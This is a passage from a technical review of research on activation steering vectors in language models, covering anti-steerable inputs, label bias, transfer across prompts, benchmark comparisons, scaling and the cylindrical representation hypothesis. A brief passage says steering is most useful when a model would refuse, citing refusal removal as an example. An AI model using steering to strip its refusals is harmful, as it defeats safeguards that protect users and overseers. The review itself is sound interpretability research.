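A poor choice of layer doesn't explain these failures. Tan and colleagues steered at layer 13 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen throughout. When they repeated the search for the best layer on the worst datasets, they found the same layer for almost all of them. They leave open whether the datasets were too small or too low in quality, whether the models lack a linear direction for some behaviours, or whether some datasets mix several behaviours that the models treat separately.

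Steering can make the target answer less likely on an anti-steerable input without changing the answer the model gives. If steering lowers propensity from 4 to 3.5, for example, the probability of the target answer falls only from 98 to 97 per cent. The share of anti-steerable inputs measures how often steering pushes in the wrong direction, so it overstates how often steering does visible harm.

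### Steerability bias

Some of the spread comes from the answer labels. All the datasets label the two options A and B, and in many the options are "Yes" and "No". Tan and colleagues balanced the data so that each label marked the target answer equally often, but the vectors still worked better when the target answer had a particular label, an effect they call steerability bias. In most datasets the vectors worked better when the target answer was "Yes" than when it was "No", while the letter that worked better varied between datasets.

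The two inputs in the first section's example, with slopes of 0.7 and −0.4, show how such a bias can produce anti-steerable inputs. Suppose the target answer is "Yes" on the first input and "No" on the second, and that the vector pushes towards both the concept and the word "Yes". Then

concept + yes = 0.7

concept − yes = −0.4

which gives 0.15 for the concept and 0.55 for "Yes". This vector mostly makes the model say "Yes". If the concept part were zero, the slopes would be 0.55 and −0.55, and half of a balanced test set would be anti-steerable. That resembles the datasets with two clusters. In some datasets, the labels do explain much of the variance in slopes, but in others most of it remains unexplained.

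Steerability bias differs from the familiar tendency of some models to answer "Yes" too often. Researchers can correct that tendency by subtracting a constant k from the propensity whenever "Yes" is the target. If propensity at strength c is m₀ + s·c, the corrected value is

(m₀ − k) + s·c

The correction changes the starting point but not the slope s, so an anti-steerable input stays anti-steerable. Balancing the training data doesn't solve the problem either, since these data were already balanced. Removing the part of the vector that separates "Yes" from "No" would help if the bias lies in the vector, but not if the model's later layers respond more strongly to the same steering when the target is "Yes".

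Free text has no answer labels, but other incidental properties of a prompt could have the same effect. Tan and colleagues expect that more such biases exist.

### Steering under changed prompts

Operators will often use a vector on prompts unlike the ones used to create it. Tan and colleagues simulated this by adding instructions to the test prompts. For a dataset about whether the model thinks humans are watching it, they added "You believe you are being watched by humans" or the opposite. They put the instruction either before the user's question or in the system prompt, the text a developer uses to set up an assistant.

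In two of the four tests, the vector came from the ordinary prompt, and the new user message either encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In the other two, the vector came from a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and the user message discouraged it, or the reverse. To measure how well a vector transferred, the researchers compared it with a vector computed from the new prompts. They scaled both vectors to the same length, then divided the first vector's slope on the new prompts by the second's. They call this ratio relative steerability.

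| Rank correlation | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Steerability under original and changed prompts | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Variance of steerability across inputs, under original and changed prompts | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Difference in unsteered propensity, and relative steerability | −0.26 | −0.46 |
| Difference in unsteered propensity, and cosine between the two prompts' vectors | −0.63 | −0.86 |

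Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompts mostly remained easy when the prompts changed, so a developer can predict roughly which behaviours will respond. But average steerability fell, especially in Qwen. The correlations in the first row don't reflect this fall because rank correlation depends only on the order of the datasets. It would be 1 even if every slope halved.

The last two rows show that a vector transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved alike, and vectors from such prompts pointed in more similar directions. This is awkward for using steering for safety, because operators usually steer a model to get behaviour it would not otherwise show, and vectors transfer less well in those cases. However, the link with relative steerability is weak, at least in Llama.

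### Dataset or model

Mostly the same datasets were easy to steer in both models. The rank correlation between steerability in the two models was 0.77 under the original prompts and 0.59 under the changed ones. Tan and colleagues also found high correlations when they added Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B, and they conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Bhattarai and Alhanai take this as a hint that a vector works only if the activations used to compute it cleanly express the concept.

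This finding counts against the idea that the details of a model's training decide how well it can be steered. The models differ in size, architecture and training data, yet the behaviours rank in much the same order of steerability in each. But all of them are finished chat models trained on huge amounts of text, so concepts common in such text could have settled in every model and rare ones in none. The correlation is therefore compatible with the link between exposure and linear structure that Merullo and colleagues found for facts.

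A "dataset" also combines a concept with a set of questions. If the questions about one trait are badly written, every model will look hard to steer towards it. Separating the effect of the concept from that of the questions would take several independently written datasets for each concept. The spread of steering effects across inputs depended less on the dataset than the average effect did, with a correlation of only 0.47 between the two models' variances.

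### Seven ways to extract the same vector

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, kept the questions the same and varied the format of the prompts used to compute the vector. They used 36 of these datasets and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each prompt included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or some combination of these, which gives seven possible formats. They computed each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others, always in the same plain format and at a multiplier of 1.

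All seven formats raised propensity on average, and none clearly beat the rest. But all were unreliable, because propensity fell for about a third of inputs. That share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. On the six least steerable datasets, some formats lowered average propensity.

The vectors themselves were much less alike than their effects.

| Vectors for the same behaviour | Cosine similarity |
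|---|---|
| Same format, different samples of 200 to 500 questions | above 0.99 |
| Formats that include the answer | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| Formats that leave out the answer | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| All seven formats | 0.07 to 0.86 |

Vectors extracted from a single format vary a great deal with 5 to 30 questions, but hardly at all with a few hundred. More data of the same kind would therefore give almost exactly the same vector, which would still push about a third of inputs the wrong way. This is strong evidence that a repeatable direction is not enough for consistent steering. Braun and colleagues found that low directional agreement was a better guide to which datasets would be unreliable, and Braun confirmed this in a later thesis.

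The similarity between formats is low partly because the recorded activations come from different computations. The researchers record the activation at the answer if the prompt includes it, and otherwise just before the model answers.

It is still odd that such different vectors should work equally well. One possibility is that they share a small useful part. Suppose two vectors of length 1 each have a component a along the same useful direction, and that the rest of one is perpendicular to the rest of the other. Their cosine is then a². A cosine of 0.07 would need only

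a = √0.07 ≈ 0.26

so each vector could owe its effect to about a quarter of its length, while the remainder reflects the format. Alternatively, the model may have several different directions that all raise propensity. Averaging the seven vectors would help to tell these apart, because an average keeps the shared part and shrinks the parts that differ. If the average steered more consistently than any single vector of the same length, the format-specific parts would probably be to blame for some of the reversals.

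### Steering free text

Operators mostly want to change what a model writes, not which multiple-choice letter it picks. In 2025, the largest comparison of methods on free text was *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It used 500 concepts from descriptions of SAE features at each of four layers (two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B). For each concept, a language model wrote replies that included it, and the researchers trained every method on 72 examples with the concept and 72 without.

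To test a vector, they steered the model while it answered ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with the concept. A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (C), how well it followed the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, but one with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0. A vector therefore can't score well if it makes the model fill every answer with the concept and ignore the question. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions and tested the best strength on five others.

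They also measured how well each method detects a concept in text, using AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. Guessing would score 0.5. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score (0 to 2) | Win rate against SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT (light fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.741 | 89.0% |
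| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE features | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| Principal component of paired differences | 0.712 | 0.127 | 45.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, even though the steering methods used a strength chosen for each concept. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, came closest among the steering methods. It learns one direction that is trained both to detect the concept and to make the model produce the example replies.

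The probe detected concepts almost as well as the best method but steered worse than SAE features, which weakens the evidence for a link between clean separation and reliable steering.

The principal component also did worse than the difference in means at both detection and steering. She and colleagues used a similar method on Crystal, so this result fits the suspicion that their choice of vector made steering seem to begin late.

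These averages show little about how consistently steering works. A mean score of 0.239 could come from about 12 per cent of replies scoring 2 and the rest 0, or from many replies with low but positive scores. Five test instructions per concept are also too few to measure how often a vector fails.

The concepts in *AxBench* may make it an unusually hard test of steering. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that the concepts come from SAE labels instead of explicit definitions of behaviour, and that the test instructions are not tailored to them. Wu and colleagues themselves say that the labels lean towards single words and miss more abstract ideas.

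Surface features seem to be the hardest to steer. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tested 150 concepts on 50 prompts each in three models of 1.7 to 3.2 billion parameters. Features such as emoji use and punctuation had much lower success rates than more abstract concepts. The outcome also depended on the prompt, and some prompts produced the concept without any steering. For example, a request to summarise an academic paper gets a formal answer anyway, but a raw success rate counts that answer as a success for a "formal tone" vector.

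*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) covered 50 behaviours, from personality traits to the impersonation of public figures, and also found large differences between types of behaviour. Given this and the multiple-choice results, a single figure for the reliability of steering probably won't hold for all concepts.

Some newer methods don't use a fixed vector. *MetaSteer* (2026) uses a nonlinear intervention that depends on the context, and evaluates it on concepts from *AxBench*. Such methods could in principle push two inputs in different directions, which a fixed vector cannot do, so their success would not show that the model has one stable direction for the concept.

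### Hundreds of concepts in one benchmark

The most favourable evidence comes from a study by Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and two colleagues. It appeared in *Science* in February 2026, according to MIT News. Their benchmark has 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, academic experts and people who love a particular place. To find each concept's direction, they train a model to distinguish activations with the concept from activations without it, then take the direction its predictions are most sensitive to. They add these directions at nearly every layer, whereas Tan and colleagues steered at only one.

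In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) re-examined the method on Llama-3.1-8B. The original version steered 49.3 per cent of the concepts successfully. They then changed only which token they took the activations from. Each prompt ends with the same four tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's reply.

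| Source of the activations | Fears steered | Moods steered | Average of five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the reply's header | 74.5% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| The word "assistant" | 9.3% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Marker that closes the header (original choice) | 10.3% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Token chosen separately at each layer | 72.7% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

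For the last row, the researchers used attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The prompts begin with an instruction, for example to speak as someone afraid of marriage. At each layer, the researchers chose the token that attended most to this instruction. They then labelled each prompt by how strongly that token attended to the instruction, rather than treating all prompts with the instruction as equally good examples. This raised success to about 95 per cent.

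The table shows why one failed recipe isn't enough to call a concept unsteerable. With the original token, about nine in ten fears looked impossible to steer towards, but another version steered three quarters of them with the same model and prompts. Some of the failures that Tan and colleagues found might also disappear with better extraction.

The choice of token mattered a lot here, but the seven formats Braun and colleagues tested did about equally well. Scoring may partly explain the difference. Braun and colleagues measured average shifts in propensity, while this benchmark counts each concept as a success or a failure. If many concepts lie just below the pass mark, a slightly better vector can turn many failures into successes.

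The same scoring method hides how much results vary across inputs. If steering worked on 70 per cent of questions for every concept, and a concept passed when steering worked on more than half, the benchmark would report 100 per cent success even though three replies in ten failed. So the 95 per cent figure does not contradict the finding that a third of inputs are anti-steerable. It means that most of these concepts have a vector that can bring them out, but not necessarily on every input. UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements*, a press release about the *Science* study, lists adapting the method to specific inputs as a next step.

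Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the method can activate concepts in ways that prompting can't. Wu and colleagues' apparently opposite finding concerns a different task. Prompting works well for getting a model to mention a harmless concept in a helpful answer, but steering is more useful when the model would refuse the request. Davarmanesh and colleagues give removing refusals as an example.

### Larger models

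Researchers disagree about whether larger models are easier to steer. The *Science* study reported that newer and larger models were more steerable, but the effect of size is hard to separate from that of newer training methods.

The Pythia family allows a cleaner comparison, because its models differ in size but were trained for the same number of steps. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tested 23 concept families in these models. The average effect of steering grew about 3.4 times between the 160-million-parameter model and the 6.9-billion-parameter one, with little change beyond 2.8 billion. The paper also counts a family as steerable if it scores above 0.1 on the measure used to predict steering, and the number of such families rose from 5 to 9. Only the growth in the average effect was measured directly by steering the models.

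*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found the opposite in three chat models, where the effect of steering on refusal shrank as size increased. It fits the results with

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

where x is the size of the model. A curve with three adjustable constants can usually be made to pass through three points, so the good fit does not establish a law.

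The paper suggests that the additional layers of a large model drown out the vector. Another possible explanation is that the paper measures changes in probability. If larger chat models are more certain whether to refuse, the same change in logits will move their probabilities less, as in the DPO example in the previous section. The paper also found that steering away from refusal worked much better than steering towards it, which would make sense if the models' probability of refusing was already close to the maximum.

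*AxBench* suggests that model size makes little difference to simple steering vectors. Layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) are at roughly the same relative depths as layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B (42 layers).

| Method and depth | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, middle layer | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| Difference in means, later layer | 0.178 | 0.158 |
| Prompting, middle-layer concepts | 0.698 | 1.075 |
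| Prompting, later-layer concepts | 0.731 | 1.072 |

The larger model followed prompts much better but was hardly any easier to steer. So as models improve at following instructions, steering may fall further behind prompting on tasks that both can do.

The choice of layers complicates comparisons of steering between models of different sizes. Davarmanesh and colleagues found that steering every layer worked best in Llama-3.1-8B. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, steering around 70 layers worked best, but steering about half of the layers did nearly as well. They also found that information about the concepts was concentrated in fewer of the layers in the larger models they studied. If researchers steer only one layer in each model, they could easily choose a good layer in the small model and a poor one in the large model.

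All these comparisons measure average effects or count concepts. They don't show whether larger models have fewer anti-steerable inputs, which would matter more for reliability.

Large models may also counteract steering while they write. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama-3.3-70B towards unrelated topics, such as body positions while it answered a maths question. The model sometimes went off topic and then corrected itself. They tested only harmless topics, so they don't know whether the model would resist steering towards harmful content. If it did, a vector could succeed at the first token of an answer but fail by the end, and a multiple-choice test would still count it as a success.

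## Why one vector helps on some inputs and backfires on others

A steering vector is an average of many differences in activations, but steering applies it to one input at a time. The vector helps only to the extent that it points in the same direction as the change that particular input needs.

Suppose activations have two dimensions, and a researcher computes a vector from three pairs whose differences all have length 1.

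| | Differences | Average | Cosine of each difference with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered set | (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.33, 0.40) | 0.64, 0.97, −0.05 |
| Aligned set | (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28), (0.96, −0.28) | (0.97, 0) | 1, 0.96, 0.96 |

In the aligned set, the average suits every pair. In the scattered set, it matches (0.8, 0.6) closely and (1, 0) moderately, but it is at slightly more than 90° to (−0.8, 0.6). If the right change for an input is (−0.8, 0.6), the vector will push it mostly sideways and slightly the wrong way, and a stronger push will move it further in the same direction.

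The differences between training pairs are only a stand-in for what a new input needs. For a small push v, the change in propensity on input x is approximately

Δm ≈ g(x) · v

where g(x), the gradient, is the direction in which the activation would have to move to raise propensity fastest. The input is anti-steerable if this product is negative. Difference in means never computes g(x). It relies on the direction that separates the two sets of examples also being one that raises propensity.

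At the last layer, g(x) is roughly w⁺ − w⁻, the output vector of the target answer minus that of its opposite. If the target is A on half of the questions and B on the other half, g(x) points in opposite directions for the two halves, so any fixed vector that helps one half harms the other equally. Adding a trait vector can work on such questions only at an earlier layer, so that later layers can combine it with the text of the options to favour the target letter. But g(x) at that earlier layer depends on the question, and its product with v may be negative for some questions.

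### Directional agreement and separation

Braun and colleagues tested whether the geometry of the training pairs explains why some datasets are harder to steer than others. For each of the 36 datasets from their comparison of prompt formats, they measured two properties of the pairs used to compute the vector.

One measurement was directional agreement, or average cosine, which is 0.52 for the scattered set above and 0.97 for the aligned one. The differences mostly pointed along the vector in the six most steerable datasets, but were much more dispersed in the six least steerable, where some were perpendicular to it. Across all 36 datasets, higher agreement went with larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. Braun reports that these rank correlations are statistically significant, but with 36 datasets a correlation of about 0.33 is enough for significance, so significance alone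 doesn't show that agreement can closely predict how well steering will work on a single dataset.

The other measurement was how well the vector separates examples with the concept from examples without it. Braun and colleagues projected every activation onto the line through the two means and computed the discriminability index:

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √( (σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2 )

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two groups' means along the line, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. Suppose the means lie at 1 and −1. If both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If both are 2, d′ is 1, and a random example with the concept lies further along the line than a random example without it only about 76 per cent of the time, assuming both groups are bell-shaped. Higher d′ was also associated with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs, and the two measurements correlated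 with each other.

Braun's thesis also compares lengths. When differences disagree, they partly cancel, so the vector is shorter than a typical difference. The average difference was about twice as long as the vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. This ratio is the reciprocal of the average cosine when each cosine is weighted by the length of its difference, so the weighted average cosine was about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable.

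A behaviour can steer well even when the average cosine is only 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, because in 4,096 dimensions a difference can be mostly perpendicular to the vector and still have a useful component along it. If every difference had a component of 1 along the vector and 2 perpendicular to it, the average cosine would be only 0.45, but the vector would still point partly the right way for every pair. A low average cosine leads to reversals only when the components along the vector vary enough for some to be negative.

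Vector length also explains part of the link between agreement and effect size. Braun added each vector at its original length, and the individual differences had broadly similar lengths across datasets. A vector whose pairs disagree is therefore shorter and changes the activations less at the same multiplier. The link between agreement and the share of anti-steerable inputs is better evidence, because shortening a vector does not change the sign of g(x) · v.

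Variation in the length of the differences seems to matter less than variation in their direction. Relative to their average, the lengths varied by similar amounts in easy and hard datasets, and each dataset's lengths formed a single bell-shaped cluster.

Difference in means may find the wrong direction for difficult behaviours that the model represents cleanly. Braun checked this with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two groups, given how each is spread. In a dataset that was hard to steer, the groups overlapped along the steering vector but not along the new direction. This is weak evidence, because Braun used the same 1,000 activations to find the direction and to test it, and a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels. Separation along the new direction also had no significant correlation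 with separation along the steering vector.

Adding an instruction or worked examples to the training prompts raised directional agreement but didn't make the resulting vectors more reliable. A likely reason is that every pair then contrasts the same two pieces of added text, so all the differences share a large component that comes from the wording. This raises their agreement without making the vector work on more inputs. Directional agreement can therefore help to compare datasets that share a format, but it's a poor target to optimise by rewriting prompts.

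Braun acknowledges that the findings are correlational. Agreement, separation and reliable steering could all result from the model having a coherent linear representation of the behaviour. Testing this would require shaping a model's representations during training and observing whether steering changes.

### What more training pairs can fix

Braun also measured how quickly the vector settles as training pairs are added. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew smaller samples of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times at each size, and compared their vectors with the reference. In most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

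These figures are compatible with a great deal of disagreement between pairs. Let c be the cosine between a typical pair's difference and the true average. If the pairs are independent and their sideways parts point in unrelated directions, a vector computed from n pairs has a cosine with the true average of about

1 / √( 1 + (1/c² − 1) / n )

| Cosine of a typical pair with the true average | 10 pairs | 150 pairs | 1,500 pairs |
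|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.995 |

In the bottom row, increasing the number of pairs from 10 to 1,500 makes the estimate of the average almost perfect, but a typical pair's cosine with that average is still 0.25. Extraction stability can therefore be close to 1 even when the vector fits many inputs poorly.

Braun found that vectors for more steerable datasets converged faster. The formula predicts this, since a vector needs fewer pairs to converge when the pairs agree more in direction. Convergence speed is therefore largely another measure of directional agreement and should not count as separate evidence.

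Braun argues that steering suffers mainly from approximation error, which remains even with unlimited data because the method is too simple, rather than estimation error, which comes from having too little data. Steering can only add the same vector to every activation, and for some behaviours no single vector is adequate.

### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, explain geometrically why adding the same vector to every input is not enough. They keep the assumption that each concept has a fixed direction, but drop a second assumption from one influential version of the linear representation hypothesis, that concepts which can vary independently have perpendicular directions under a suitable way of measuring angles. If that second assumption held, an operator could change one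 concept without disturbing any other.

Concept directions can't all be perpendicular if there are more concepts than dimensions, because a space with d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Some must therefore overlap, as in superposition. Gao and colleagues infer that some interference between concepts is unavoidable, even if the vector is computed well.

For a given input, let r be the current activation and r_c the activation for a fluent reply that expresses the target concept. The difference between them is the ideal change for that input, and it combines contributions from many concepts:

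r_c − r = α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + αₙaₙ

Each a is a concept's direction, and each α is how much that concept has to change. Suppose the target concept contributes (2, 1) and all the others together contribute (1, −1). The ideal change is their sum, (3, 0), which Gao and colleagues call the axis. The components perpendicular to it, 1 and −1, cancel.

Now compare two steering vectors, (3, 1) and (3, −1). Both have a cosine of 0.95 with the axis, but they contain different amounts of the target concept:

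(3, 1) ≈ 1.33 × (2, 1) + 0.33 × (1, −1)

(3, −1) ≈ 0.67 × (2, 1) + 1.67 × (1, −1)

The vector (3, 1) contains twice as much of the target concept as (3, −1), so it should produce the concept sooner. Both vectors have the same cosine similarity with the ideal change.

Real activations have thousands of sideways directions, which Gao and colleagues summarise with a plane perpendicular to the axis. One direction in the plane is the sideways part of the target concept, and the other is the main direction among the sideways parts of the remaining concepts. The axis and the plane give the cylinder its name. A steering vector's sideways part promotes the target concept at some angles in this plane, called sensitive sectors, and delays or suppresses the concept at others. Each input needs its own mixture of changes, so each has its own axis and sectors. A vector averaged over many inputs may fall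 in a sensitive sector for one input and outside it for another.

According to the hypothesis, the effect of steering is also only partly predictable. We can compute the length of the steering vector's sideways part from that vector and the input's ideal change. But Gao and colleagues argue that we can't reliably tell from these two vectors whether the sideways part falls in a sensitive sector, because many mixtures of concepts add up to the same ideal change.

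Their proof appears to have a gap. The sideways parts must cancel, as 1 and −1 do in the example, so the target's part is always the same size as the others' combined. But the proof contrasts a case where it is larger with a case where it is smaller. The conclusion could still be right, because nobody knows the target's exact direction and therefore which side of the axis it lies on. Even then, it would apply only to what can be learned from these two vectors. Other measurements on the same input, such as g(x), might still predict the result.

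### Tests of the cylinder

Gao and colleagues looked for the cylinder in Gemma-2B-IT, a small chat model from Google. For each input, they optimised steering vectors of 20 different lengths to make a chosen reply more likely and the original one less likely. They took the main direction of variation among these vectors as the axis and the next two directions as the plane. They added vectors from across this cylinder to the model and recorded the loss, which is low when the chosen reply is likely and the original reply is not.

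The loss depended on the angle, and the good and bad angles changed little as steering along the axis grew stronger. For one input, replies from both kinds of sector expressed the concept under weaker steering, but only those from the sensitive sector still did under stronger steering. For another input, strong enough steering produced the concept at every angle. Changing the target concept from C/C++ syntax to HTML/CSS attributes changed the sectors for the same input.

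The average loss varied less on random cylinders than on optimised ones, by 0.07 compared with 0.51 between angles and by 1.59 compared with 6.05 along the axis. This shows that the optimised directions affect the loss more than random ones do, but it's weak evidence for the hypothesis. Around almost any point, a smooth function falls on one side and rises on the other, so good and bad sectors would appear even if concepts did not combine in the way Gao and colleagues propose.

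They also steered with vectors for 100 concepts from *AxBench* in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and tested three predictions.

They first shrank the sideways part of each steering vector in 25 steps, without changing the part along the input's ideal change. As the sideways part shrank, the concept took higher steering strengths to appear, and the text stayed coherent up to higher strengths. The better coherence could come from a shorter vector doing less damage. But if the sideways part were only noise, shrinking it would not make the concept harder to bring out, so some of what looks like error must help produce the concept.

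Another prediction concerns the angle θ between the steering vector and the ideal change. Gao and colleagues derive a formula in which steerability is proportional to

sinᵐθ · cosⁿθ

For each total of the two exponents, the researchers searched for the split that correlated best with measured steerability. As they had predicted, the best correlations formed a single peak as the total varied. This is the least convincing of the three tests because they chose the exponents to fit the data. The formula also gives zero steerability when θ is 0, although the paper elsewhere describes a push straight along the axis as ideal and sufficient.

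The last test is the most relevant to backfiring. It measured the strength at which each concept first appeared in the reply to each test question, then compared every pair of questions. If similar ideal changes meant similar sectors, questions with similar ideal changes should need similar strengths. The correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. All three tests showed the same pattern on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

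Poor measurement can also produce a null result. Each reply had at most 32 tokens, and a judge model decided whether it expressed the concept. The judge agreed with a human on 94 per cent of 102 replies, so its errors probably don't explain the whole result. But Gao and colleagues don't show how much slightly rewording a question would change the threshold strength. If the threshold varied a lot, even a perfect measure of similarity would correlate weakly with it.

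This null result is compatible with Braun's findings, because directional agreement predicts how reliable steering is over a whole dataset, whereas Gao and colleagues compared individual questions. They describe steerability as irregular for single inputs but measurable in aggregate. They consider directional agreement more informative than separation, because separation measures only distance along the axis and not the sideways part.

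*What Can We Actually Steer?* (Bas and Novak, 2025) reports cases where separation fails to predict steering, as well as a large gap between kinds of behaviour. Steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 from prompting Llama-3.1-8B, but only 51.4 for imitating public figures, where prompting scored 88.7. Bas and Novak suggest that steering is poor at supplying knowledge that is not already active in the context. A related explanation may be that the steering vector is an average. A cheerful answer may need much the same change whatever the question, but imitating a particular politician requires different facts and opinions for each topic, and one vector can't hold them all.

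### Spurious features and denoising

A more optimistic view is that the average includes features unrelated to the concept. If so, removing them should make the vector more reliable. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. They passed the training activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), kept only the top k features, and rebuilt the activations from those. They then computed the steering vector from the rebuilt activations by a standard method, either a difference in means or a linear probe.

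Cleaning the vectors reportedly raised the success rate of steering significantly on a series of challenging, high-level concepts. This is some evidence that the original vectors contained something that interfered with steering.

Zhao and colleagues describe the problem partly as random noise in the data. Random noise should shrink as the number of pairs grows, and in Braun's datasets a few hundred pairs removed most of it. With that much data, denoising could help only by removing irrelevant features that consistently accompany the concept, such as a formal style that appears in most of the honest examples. But an SAE that ranks features by how well they distinguish the two sets of examples might keep those features, because they also distinguish the sets well.

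The two-dimensional example shows when cleaning can work. Suppose the vertical coordinate represents the concept and the horizontal one a spurious feature. Removing the horizontal coordinate from the scattered set leaves (0, 0), (0, 0.6) and (0, 0.6), whose average is (0, 0.4). None of the three pairs opposes this vector, so the reversal disappears.

Now suppose the horizontal coordinate is the concept. Removing the vertical one leaves (1, 0), (0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0), with an average of (0.33, 0). This vector contains only the concept, but the last pair now points in exactly the opposite direction, with a cosine of −1 instead of −0.05. A higher average success rate after denoising therefore doesn't show that fewer inputs backfire.

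### Telling removable noise from real variation

Trying different vectors on the same inputs can help explain why steering backfires. If some inputs need the opposite change, they should backfire with every reasonable vector for the behaviour. If the cause is contamination that differs between vectors, different inputs should backfire with each vector. Braun compared the effects of vectors from the seven prompt formats and found that mostly the same datasets were easy to steer, with many correlations above 0.8. The effects on individual questions were much less consistent across vectors. The effects of the vector from worked examples alone were negatively correlated with those of many others.

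This suggests that many reversals aren't fixed by the input alone, which gives some support to the contamination view. It also complicates Braun's conclusion that unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents the behaviour and that better training data can't fix it. But the result is also consistent with the cylindrical hypothesis, because two vectors may fall in different sectors for the same input. Each input could then have a vector that works, even if no single vector works for all of them.

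A researcher could separate these explanations by cleaning a vector, restoring its original length, and measuring the slope on every test input before and after. Restoring the length matters because a shorter vector can appear safer just by having less effect. If contamination is the cause, the share of anti-steerable inputs should fall. If the same inputs still backfire, or cleaning only changes which ones do, the cause is something else.

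A researcher could also estimate how well the best possible single vector does by using the gradients g(x) to search for one that raises propensity on as many training inputs as possible. They would have to test it on new inputs, because with 500 training inputs and 4,096 dimensions, some vector almost always works on all 500, even if the inputs have nothing in common. If the best vector still backfired on, say, a quarter of new inputs, finding a better way to extract a constant vector probably wouldn't help much, and the operator would need an intervention that depends on the input.

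## Predicting which models, layers and concepts can be steered

Testing a steering vector properly takes many runs, because the result depends on the layer, the strength and the input. A measurement on unsteered activations would take much less compute and could help a developer choose which models, concepts or layers to try. Directional agreement already gives a rough ranking of concepts, and several researchers have looked for better predictors.

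If stable representations make steering work, a measure of stability should be a good predictor. Raju tested this most directly, in *The Geometric Canary*.

### Geometric stability as a forecast

Raju's measures start from a distance matrix, a table with one entry for every pair of inputs. If x_i and x_j are the vectors for two inputs, the entry is

D_ij = 1 − cos(x_i, x_j)

The label-free measure is the split-half score from the first section. If ρ is rank correlation, and D^A and D^B are the distance matrices for the two halves of the coordinates, it is

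S_free = average over 30 splits of ρ(D^A, D^B)

The main label-based measure compares the full distance matrix with an ideal one, L, whose entries are 0 for inputs with the same label and 1 for inputs with different labels:

S_label = ρ(D, L)

S_label is high when inputs with the same label lie closer together than inputs with different labels. It can't reach 1, because L has only two values. With two equally common labels, the maximum is about 0.87.

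Raju also defines three other label-based measures. If μ_c is the mean of the n_c inputs in class c, and μ is the mean of all inputs, they are

variance ratio = Σ n_c |μ_c − μ|² / Σ |x_i − μ|²

separation ratio = mean distance between classes / mean distance within classes

discriminant stability = average of |w · w_b|

In the last one, w is the unit-length direction that linear discriminant analysis finds in all the data, and w_b is the direction it finds in a random subsample. This resembles extraction stability, so it would be the most relevant of the four to the hypothesis, but Raju reports correlations with steering only for S_label.

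The models were sentence embedders, which turn a sentence into a single vector for tasks such as search and do not write text. Raju tested 69 of them on artificial sentences with positive or negative sentiment. Raju also tested 35 of these on classifying film-review sentences by sentiment (SST-2) and sentence pairs by whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI).

For each embedder, Raju computed the measures on one part of the data and trained a classifier on another. The steering direction was the classifier's weight vector or, for MNLI, the main axis of its weights for the three classes. Raju added multiples of this direction, from −2 to 2, to the embeddings and recorded the largest fall in the classifier's accuracy.

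| Rank correlation with the fall in accuracy | Artificial sentences | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-based agreement (S_label) | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
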